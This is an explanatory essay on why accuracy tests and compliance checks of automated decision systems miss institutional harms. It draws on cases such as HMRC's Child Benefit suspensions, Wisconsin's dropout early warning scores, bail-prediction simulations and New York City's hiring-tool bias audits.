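# Detecting institutional harms that accuracy and compliance evaluations miss

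## What accuracy checks, compliance checks and institutional harm are

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a visa or a job interview. They usually evaluate it by testing how often it is right (accuracy) and checking that it meets the rules that apply to it (compliance). Institutional harm is a lasting loss in the ability of an institution, such as a court system, a welfare service or a university, to serve its purpose, give reasons for its decisions, correct its errors or answer to the people it governs. Software can pass both checks while the organisation using it moves work onto the public, closes a route of appeal or loses the staff who knew how to examine a case. Research on the problem comes from computer science, law, public audit and political philosophy, which use the same words differently, so the terms need defining first.

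### Automated decision systems and the two usual checks

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes three ways of building one. Programmers can translate written rules into code, as when an agency automates its existing eligibility policy. They can train a model to imitate people's past decisions, such as the grades teachers gave to essays. Or they can choose an outcome, such as repayment of a loan, and use a computer to find which facts about past applicants predicted it.

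A system still counts as automated decision-making when an official signs off on the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains when the country's rules on these systems bind federal departments, covers tools that give an officer a score, a summary or matched records while the officer is deciding. It excludes software that applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion is too broad for the study of institutions, because even simple rules in code can leave out facts that nobody foresaw. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for allocating home care that had a field for foot problems, in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

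Accuracy evaluation compares a system's outputs with recorded answers and counts the matches. Examples include benchmark scores and the error rates by sex or race that make up most bias audits. Compliance evaluation checks whether an organisation has taken the steps, produced the documents or met the thresholds that a law, standard or policy requires. The Canadian directive, for instance, requires departments to assess a system's impacts, be transparent, ensure quality, provide recourse and report publicly. These duties cover much more than accuracy, but a reviewer can confirm that recourse exists without learning how many people manage to use it.

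### An imaginary benefits office

Imagine a benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a year and pays 500 of them wrongly. It buys a tool that flags 1,000 claims as suspect. Suppose too that a full review later establishes the truth about every claim, so that the office can fill in this table:

| | Wrongly paid | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
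| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool classifies 400 + 8,900 = 9,300 claims correctly, an accuracy of 93%. A tool that flagged no claims would be correct on the 9,500 sound ones and score 95%, so accuracy is a poor guide here even to the tool's usefulness. Other ratios are more informative. The tool catches 80% of the bad claims, and 40% of its flags are correct, compared with 5% if staff picked claims at random. It also wrongly flags 600 claims, or 6.3% of all sound claims. Assuming this rate is the same for every group the auditors compare, the tool passes its bias audit.

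In year one, the office keeps paying flagged claims while staff check them, which takes four weeks on average. A claimant with a sound claim may never hear about the flag. In year two, the office stops payment on the day of the flag and resumes it when the claimant has proved entitlement, which also takes four weeks. The software and the mix of claims are the same, so every figure in the last paragraph still holds. But the burden of proof has moved from the office to the claimant, and the 600 people with sound claims now go a total of 2,400 weeks without payment, up from zero in year one.

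Hardt (2017), in *CS 294*, a university course on fairness in machine learning, calls a fairness criterion observational if it is a property of the joint distribution of four variables: the facts about a person (*X*), a sensitive attribute such as race or gender (*A*), the system's output (*C*) and the actual outcome (*Y*). What the office does to a person after a flag is a fifth variable. Any score computed from the other four therefore comes out the same in both years, provided that the new practice does not change who claims or what the office records. In a real office it might well change the records. If staff treated a failure to reply as proof of a bad claim, every eligible person who gave up on the paperwork would make the tool look more accurate. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) accordingly treats a prediction in use as an intervention.

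A compliance check could also miss the change. The Canadian guide lists modifications that bring an older system under the directive, including better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients and use for another service. The imaginary office has made none of these. It has changed a payment rule, and the software functions as before. The list is not exhaustive, however, and a strict reviewer might argue that stopping payment changes the system's function.

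A case close to the imaginary office's year two happened in Britain. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it used Home Office flight records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. In a rollout that began in August 2025, it opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspending payment in each and asking the claimant for proof of UK residence. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 59% of those claimants turned out to be eligible and 38% did not, so the share of correct flags was near the imaginary office's 40%. HMRC tracked compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It counted claimants' calls but did not directly measure their experience, and it could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. The cross-government board that approved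 the data sharing had no remit over what HMRC did with a match.

The real case is less clear-cut than the invented one, because HMRC had also suspended payments immediately in its 2024 pilot. For the rollout, it dropped an early check of payroll records that had cleared claimants with jobs in the UK, so the quality of its targeting changed along with the burden on claimants. HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone. HMRC also told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided each suspension, although showing matched records to an officer would fall within the Canadian definition. From March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspended payments,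 which partly reverses the change between year one and year two in the invented case. Taken alone, this is an improvement that would not show up in any accuracy figure.

### Harm to a person and harm to an institution

HMRC is an organisation within a wider institution, the welfare system, which is a lasting set of roles, rules and shared expectations about who owes what to whom. In the law article *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) similarly distinguish the norms that govern a field, such as medicine, from the hospitals that put them into practice. They emphasise institutions' purpose, assigned roles, accountability and capacity to adapt. Their example of adaptation is the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to cure polio, which turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the polio vaccine succeeded. A change in how an institution works, or even in its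 purpose, therefore does not prove that it has been damaged.

The surrounding regime is the set of legal rules, burdens of proof, appeal routes, funding and professional norms within which an organisation decides. It sits between the institution and the single decision. The imaginary office changed its regime in year two but kept the same tool. It also changed a power relation, meaning who can decide for, refuse, monitor or withhold options from whom, and who can contest the result or leave. Benefit claimants can contest a decision with effort, but they cannot choose a different welfare state to claim from.

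A family that goes a month without money is harmed whatever happens next. Whether the institution is also harmed depends on how well it can still prevent or correct such losses. If the office notices the 600 suspensions, pays the arrears, explains what went wrong and changes the rule, people have been harmed but the institution has worked. If the office has instead dismissed the staff who checked flagged claims, its letters give no reason for a suspension, and managers never see the results of appeals, it has lost the means of finding wrong decisions, even if it makes none for a year. Taxonomies of AI harm draw this boundary in different places, but detecting harm to people requires records of what happened to them, while detecting harm to the institution requires records of what it can still do.

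By this test, the move to year two alone is a warning sign but not proof of institutional harm. It becomes institutional harm if claimants with valid claims persistently cannot get errors corrected, or if the office can no longer explain why it paid one person and cut off another. The evidence in the British case is also mixed. The National Audit Office found distress among claimants, damage to public trust, and major decisions taken at too low a level with nobody clearly accountable for them. It also found that HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the first problems, commissioned an internal audit and rebuilt the process. These responses show that HMRC kept much of its ability to correct its mistakes.

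### Power and legitimacy

The philosopher Seth Lazar's account of power describes what changes between an office and its claimants in a case like this. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes how automated systems serve this power. The people who run them can allocate money or penalties, add or remove someone's options, and influence what people believe by choosing what they see.

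Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is the size and certainty of the effect on a person. A lender that can disable a car automatically after a missed payment has a greater degree of power than one that must send debt collectors, even if the debt is the same. Scope is how much of the person's life the power covers. Concentration is how many people are subject to the power of the same person or group. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The head of the firm that made it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by preferring one definition of fairness to another, which no individual could previously do outside the legislative and judicial process. In the imaginary office, the main change is in degree, because a flag that used to start a check now stops a person's income.

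Whether the office is entitled to stop payments before establishing anything is a question of legitimacy, and equal treatment of groups does not answer it. Even if the office wrongly suspends men and women at exactly the same rate, each of the 600 can still ask what right it had to stop the money. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that this question comes before fairness between groups. They note that making face recognition equally accurate for all races does not address the concern of someone who fears its use for oppression.

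Scholars disagree about what legitimacy is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan start from public belief, arguing that institutions need people to see them as broadly in line with social values. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reply that the public can be mistaken. Enron and Volkswagen, for example, had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They define legitimacy as a relation between a decision-maker and the person subject to the decision, which holds when the decision-maker's power over that person is morally permissible. They also deny that accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency can make that power legitimate. For example, being far better with money than your friend doesn't give you the right to run your friend's finances.

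Lazar sets out three standards for the use of power. The aim must be justified (*what*), the procedure must be right (*how*), and the people in charge must have the authority to act (*who*). Stone and Mittelstadt mostly reserve "legitimacy" for the third standard, whereas Lazar calls the second "procedural legitimacy". Procedural legitimacy requires that the powerful use no more power than their purpose needs, that they follow rules known in advance and treat like cases alike, that a person facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and mount a defence, and that someone can hold the decision-makers to account. This is the easiest of the three standards to check against records, because procedures produce letters, case files and appeals. Authority is harder to check. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that when a decision-maker's power over people changes, the new relation needs fresh legitimation.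 They note that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, denying that AI creates any such need where the state was already coercing people. HMRC held that Child Benefit law already gave it the discretion to suspend payments.

### Why a measure needs a baseline and a standard

Finding a power relation does not show that anything is wrong with it, as Lazar argues against some critics of technology. Power can protect the weak from the strong and serve social justice. The arrangement that software replaced was not necessarily better, either. Discretion, an official's authority to judge a case on its merits instead of applying a fixed rule, would have corrected the amputee's assessment. But it also means that the outcome of a claim can depend on which official decides it, even when each official is perfectly consistent. Written policies can be just as hard to defend. Barocas, Hardt and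 Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose rules, written by people, placed veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why.

The same difficulty arises in the dispute over Hartzog and Silbey's article, which calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the law school dean Andrew Perlman asked what Hartzog and Silbey were comparing AI with. To him, they seemed to be comparing it with ideal courts and universities, when real ones are often slow, opaque or inaccessible. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell in 2026, quotes Perlman's best example, which is that imperfect AI help with a legal problem looks bad compared with a competent lawyer but rather better compared with no help at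 all. Horwitz thinks the objection partly misses Hartzog and Silbey's point, because they care about institutions as social processes and not only about their output, but he agrees that respect for institutional roles was declining before AI arrived.

Perlman's question should be asked of any measure of institutional harm, and it has two parts. The first is which baseline to use, which could be year one in the same office, a similar office without the tool, or an estimate of what would have happened if the office had never bought it. The second is which standard to apply, since the same facts can count as progress or as damage. In year one, the 400 bad claims that the tool caught stayed in payment for four weeks each while staff checked them. The new rule prevents those 1,600 weeks of wrong payments. A manager who counts money wrongly paid will therefore report year two as a clear improvement,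 while one who counts money wrongly withheld will report 2,400 weeks of damage.

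## What a prediction score leaves out once an organisation acts on it

A prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, and an accuracy test does not cover the action. The imaginary benefits office could therefore keep its 93% accuracy while changing what a flag meant for claimants. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that an organisation changes its programme when it starts using a predictive model, so the evaluation should cover the changed programme. That means following the whole chain from the organisation's records to what happens to people.

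### From record to outcome

Take a school that predicts which students will fail to graduate and offers tutoring to those at greatest risk.

| Step | In the school | What an accuracy score uses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Test results, absences, suspensions | The records as they stand, gaps and errors included |
| Prediction | A 60% chance of graduating | The prediction itself |
| Decision | A counsellor puts the student on the tutoring list, or doesn't | Nothing |
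| Action | The student gets tutoring, or the tutor never turns up | Nothing |
| Outcome | The student graduates or drops out | Whether the prediction matched, but not why |

An accurate prediction can be useless if staff don't act on it. In a pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that officials often override algorithms too. When staff do act on predictions, people can benefit. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

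Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to score it. If a high-risk label gets a student tutoring and the student then graduates, the prediction counts as an error, so helping the student lowers the measured accuracy. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) calls such a label a self-negating prophecy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Setting higher bail for defendants predicted to reoffend could therefore harm them while making the predictions more accurate.

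### Prediction loss and the value of a policy

The difference can be written down exactly. Let *X* be the recorded facts about a student, *Y* the outcome (1 for graduating, 0 for not) and *f*(*X*) the predicted chance of graduating. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, such as the square of the gap between *f*(*X*) and *Y*. A student who graduates after a prediction of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.01, and one who graduates after a prediction of 0.6 adds 0.16. The prediction loss is the average penalty over all students:

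E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Now let π be the school's policy, a rule that turns the facts about a student into a decision, with 1 for tutoring and 0 for none. Each student has two potential outcomes: *Y*(1) with tutoring and *Y*(0) without it. The graduation rate under the policy is

E[*Y*(π(*X*))] = E[*Y*(0)] + E[π(*X*) × (*Y*(1) − *Y*(0))]

Here E[*Y*(0)] is the graduation rate if the school tutors nobody, and the rest is what tutoring adds among the students who get it. The predictor *f* estimates a student's chance of graduating, but the school's results depend on how much tutoring would change that chance.

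Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places. One hundred students each have a 50% chance of graduating, mostly because they have to earn money, and tutoring would raise it to 52%. Another 100 are failing maths and have a 75% chance, which tutoring would raise to 90%. Giving the places to the students at greatest risk would produce two more graduates on average, while giving them to the other group would produce 15 more. A more accurate predictor would not help the school choose, because the predicted risks are already correct.

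Nobody can see both *Y*(0), a student's outcome without tutoring, and *Y*(1), the same student's outcome with it. If a tutored student graduates, the school cannot look up whether she would have graduated anyway. Accuracy is easy to measure because it depends only on the outcome that happened. The value of a policy also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which researchers have to estimate from other students, ideally by choosing at random who gets help.

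### Proxy outcomes and thresholds

Both formulas depend on what the organisation records as *Y*. Wang and colleagues distinguish the construct, what a decision-maker cares about, from the target, the recorded quantity that stands in for it. ImpactPro, a program that selects patients for extra care, was meant to find people with high medical needs but predicted healthcare costs instead. Some people have low costs because they cannot get the care they need, so even a perfect prediction of costs would rank them below healthier people with better access to doctors.

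An organisation also needs a threshold to act on a score. Suppose an action imposes a burden *c* for each person it reaches, and preventing the predicted harm is worth *b*. If the action always works, it is worth taking when the risk *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. An organisation that values prevention at ten times the burden of acting should act when the risk is above 10%. It cannot get *c* or *b* from the model's training data, because they are judgements about how bad the burden and the harm are.

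AUC, a common accuracy measure, does not depend on the threshold at which an organisation acts on a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing, and found that most of the frequently used measures were fairly insensitive to which kind of error a model makes. Such measures may be good enough for comparing learning algorithms, but a benefits office needs to know whether it is paying ineligible people or refusing eligible ones.

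### Wisconsin's dropout early warning system

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system estimated each middle-grade student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, family income and the make-up of the student's year group. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results.

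The scores were fairly accurate. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students and found that nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk. Most students labelled high-risk also graduated on time, at just under 70%. The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that Knowles (2015) estimated in *Of Needles and Haystacks*, which presented the system.

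The results by race show that comparing accuracy between groups can mislead. The scores generally underestimated students' chances of graduating, but less so for non-White students, so in that sense the system was more accurate for them. But among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 35 out of 100 and non-White students around 60. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

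Schools largely decided what to do when a student was labelled high-risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction recommended that they start with these students but did not require it, and the label could lead to counselling, tutoring or something else. The department's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, describes the score as "a starting point for inquiry". A working paper, *DEWS and the Proposed EWIMS Dashboard* (2016), raised the question of how a department that does not serve students could have more influence on the people who do. About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system each year. The department offered training, but Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools still lacked the guidance and money to turn scores into effective help.

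To find out whether the labels improved graduation, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and below the cut-off for a high-risk label. The department added a margin of error, usually about three points, to each student's score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 78.5. Students with totals of 78.4 and 78.6 are practically the same, but only the first gets the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off estimates the label's effect.

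Among 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, receiving the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Students on the two sides had similar characteristics, and the team found no sign of score manipulation near the cutoff. Liu and colleagues summarise the study as suggesting "weak or null effects", which is a little too negative because the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect was about five points, zero or slightly harmful. A five-point effect would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

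The design is also limited to students near a cut-off, and it would overstate the total benefit if counsellors took time from students just above the cut-off to help those just below it.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Adding individual facts improved several measures of accuracy by roughly 10%. But when each model was used to pick the 11% of students at greatest risk, 61% of the group chosen with individual facts graduated on time, compared with 68% of the group chosen without them. Both groups had plenty of room to improve. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150 students. If help raises each selected student's chance of graduating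 by five percentage points, it produces about 360 more graduates whichever model the state uses.

The comparison depends on the assumption that help adds the same number of points in both groups, which the study did not test. The individual list contains about 2,790 students who would otherwise miss graduation, and the school list about 2,290. If help instead led one in eight of these students to graduate, the individual list would produce roughly 350 extra graduates and the school list 290. School-level targeting also tends to miss struggling students in successful districts, but it allows remedies such as smaller classes, which no individual score can trigger. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was much more actionable, though the paper warns against assuming that it would work in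 less segregated or otherwise very different places.

The choice of model therefore affects who has to change. An individual score directs attention to a student's absences, whereas a school-level score directs it to the school's budget. The individual model is more accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the state should act on absences or budgets. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

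### The case against predictive optimisation

Wisconsin's system is an example of what Wang and colleagues call predictive optimisation, in which an organisation makes decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions about their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight in detail, from child protection to life insurance. The same seven flaws recurred. They conclude that people should regard any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

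A good accuracy test can expose three of the flaws. First, a tool may not suit the place that uses it. The Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but violent reoffending in some places that used it was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Second, the future may be hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but outside researchers measured 0.63. Third, a tool may work less well for some groups than for others, which a bias audit can often find.

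The other four problems can persist at any level of accuracy. A correct prediction may lead to a bad decision, and the target may be a poor proxy. People may have no way to contest a decision, and adding one requires staff, which reduces the savings that justified adopting the tool. People may also adapt to the score. One proposal for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years of life they stood to gain from a transplant. This would have favoured people whose kidneys failed when they were young, weakening the incentive for people to look after their kidneys.

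The list of flaws is more convincing than the presumption of illegitimacy, because Wisconsin's scores predicted graduation reasonably well and Georgia State's trial suggests that data can guide useful help. But the presumption only shifts the burden of proof to developers. A developer with a trial like Georgia State's could meet much of that burden, but most offer accuracy figures instead.

### Narayanan's category-error argument

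*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), a later paper by one of the four critics, makes a related argument about fairness. The statistical fairness of a piece of software is only loosely connected with what happens to people, and no test of the software alone can establish whether an organisation makes decisions fairly. The category error is to measure the software and report the result as the fairness of the decisions.

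Narayanan's main example is hiring tools. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tried a video-interview tool called Retorio, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool like this could pass a bias audit if it were equally arbitrary with everyone. Employers tend to use such tools for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build them. The indignity of performing for a machine therefore falls mostly on people with lower incomes, and a fairness measure of one system at a time cannot detect that.

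Narayanan's alternative is to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole arrangement by which an organisation sets goals, turns them into policies and decides cases. Software can change how these parts fit together. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and discover their priorities by choosing between actual policies. A machine-learning model, however, needs its goal in advance, and the person who sets it may be a programmer who picks whatever is convenient to predict. Narayanan argues that algorithms for allocating organs have favoured maximising the benefit from transplants over other ideas of who deserves one, without much public debate. Setting goals this way transfers authority to whoever chooses them, which could happen even with a perfectly accurate model.

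"Category error" is arguably too strong, because a property of the software can still be evidence about the organisation. For example, Amazon scrapped a CV screener after finding that it was biased against women. Narayanan accepts this point and treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that might reveal a discriminatory process. He also wants more measurement of the costs of appeals and human oversight. His proposal is difficult to put into practice because an organisation has no single score, so evaluators must decide which of its effects to measure.

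### The bail simulations and the value of liberty

The case for using prediction algorithms is strongest where officials already rely on predictions. A judge who jails a defendant before trial is usually guessing what that person would do if released, so an algorithm only has to guess better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) tested this by simulating what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to release. In the simulation results that Narayanan quotes, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

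Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it for the simulation. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers used the people whom lenient judges release as evidence about similar people whom strict judges jail. They were trying to estimate E[*Y*(π(*X*))], which goes well beyond testing accuracy. But no court had carried out the policy, and the estimate assumes that the algorithm's choices take effect. In the main simulation, "crime" is shorthand for failing to appear in court.

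Kleinberg and colleagues leave the balance between crime and detention to judges and society, arguing that better prediction helps whatever balance they choose. To find out what balance people would choose, the law professors Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend a given time in jail. For the median respondent, one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days were as bad as a robbery, and a month was as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

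A month in jail does as much harm as preventing an aggravated assault does good, so the threshold *c*/*b* is one. To justify a month's detention on that ground, a court would have to be practically certain that the defendant would otherwise commit such an assault. Real risk scores indicate far lower probabilities. In one study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such rearrest.

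Rearrests undercount crimes, so this figure makes detention look less effective than it is. But even if only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the court would still have to jail ten people to prevent one. A more serious objection is that many people would give less weight to an accused person's suffering than to a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong, but find it very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Their survey also leaves out flight risk, which matters for a simulation based on missed court dates.

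The two studies are compatible. Suppose judges jail 1,000 people, and by using the algorithm the court could jail only 581 with no more crime. The 419 people released would be much better off, but the simulation doesn't show that jailing the other 581 is justified. If the court instead kept jailing 1,000 people and used the algorithm to reduce crime, its figures would also improve, but every unjustified detention would remain or be moved to somebody else.

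### What accuracy tests and outcome studies are for

Accuracy testing is still necessary because a tool can direct help to the right people only if it can identify them. In an outside test, the sepsis tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Changing how the ward responded to alerts would not have found the patients the tool missed. Organisations should run these tests on their own cases, since a vendor's figures often come from a different population, and repeat them as their own population changes. They should also check how the score ranks equally needy people from different groups, since that ranking was the problem in Wisconsin.

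Studies of outcomes measure much of what accuracy leaves out, but they can miss changes that affect everyone. Suppose risk scores had led Wisconsin's counsellors to spend less time with all their students, lowering graduation by two points on both sides of the cut-off. Comparing students on either side would not have revealed the drop. A trial that assigns whole schools at random can detect such a change. Perdomo and colleagues describe one, run by the US Department of Education in 73 schools, in which early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

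Even that kind of trial covers only the outcomes that researchers decide to record. If a school stopped letting parents challenge a label, the change might not affect absence or grades. A bail algorithm could reduce crime and jailing while defendants lost the chance to dispute the evidence against them. *Y* could include such changes, but someone would have to notice them first. Liu and colleagues add that courts often adopt risk tools alongside other reforms, so it is hard to tell whether the tool caused any fall in the jail population. An evaluator therefore needs a dated record of the rules, who could challenge a decision, and what else changed at the time, as well as the figures for crime or graduation.

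## How systems pass legal and ethical checks while harm goes unseen

A compliance file is sometimes a good dated record of an organisation's rules and appeal routes, but an organisation can complete the file and still do harm that a reviewer would never notice. This can happen in four ways. The rule may cover the wrong thing. For instance, the board that approved HMRC's use of flight records had no remit over what HMRC did with a match. The organisation may be free to decide whether the rule applies to it. Outsiders may have no way to check the evidence it offers. Or the required document may be treated as proof that the goal has been met, so that an employer with a written policy against discrimination is assumed not to discriminate.

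### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists of law use the term symbolic compliance for producing documents in place of meeting goals, and they studied it long before employers used machine learning. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices, written rules and grievance procedures. These showed good faith, but an employer could adopt them without changing whom it hired or promoted. Edelman argued that a law is especially open to this response when its terms are vague, it regulates procedures more than results, and enforcement is weak.

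Courts can then adopt employers' idea of compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a policy or grievance procedure as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether it worked.

Some of these structures work, and comparing them with results shows which. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly made this comparison for 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black men in management, while making specific people responsible for that goal did more.

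### What New York City's bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has all three features Edelman identified. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It covers tools that use machine learning or statistics to make, or substantially assist, hiring and promotion decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates.

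For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, along with the combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that ratio, though the employer may still be breaking other laws.

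The ratio compares groups, so it does not reflect changes that affect everyone. If the employer becomes ten times as selective and lets through five men and four women, the ratio is still 0.8. The law also does not require anyone to show that the tool finds good employees, so the arbitrary hiring software that Narayanan criticised could score close to 1.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

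The audit also leaves out disability, pregnancy and age. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others that attributes this gap and the narrow definition of covered tools partly to industry lobbying. DCWP's page invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice. An applicant who received the notice and read the published audit, but thought the tool had treated her unfairly, would have none of these to report.

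### Employers decide whether the law covers them

DCWP's rules narrow the law to cases where an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Each employer judges for itself how much weight it gives the output, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgement.

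In *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study conducted in the law's first months, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%). These rates are low for a city where automated hiring tools seem common, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's definition. Others may never have heard of the law, or may have emailed the notice to applicants or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

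Employers also have a reason to stay silent. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, a job advert or an applicant. A published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination claim that costs far more. An employer that dislikes its audit result might therefore keep it private. This may be one reason nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

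Applicants can do little with the information even when they get it. Employers must tell them in the notice that they may ask for an alternative selection process, but don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability. The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August on a state audit that raised concerns about the city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

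### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) kept no public collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

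The audits did reveal possible problems, since 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This fits the students' finding, because an audit contains many ratios and one can be low when almost all the others are high. But readers often could not tell what a ratio meant for the company that posted it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants. Audits of tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, appeared to share the same underlying results at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington.

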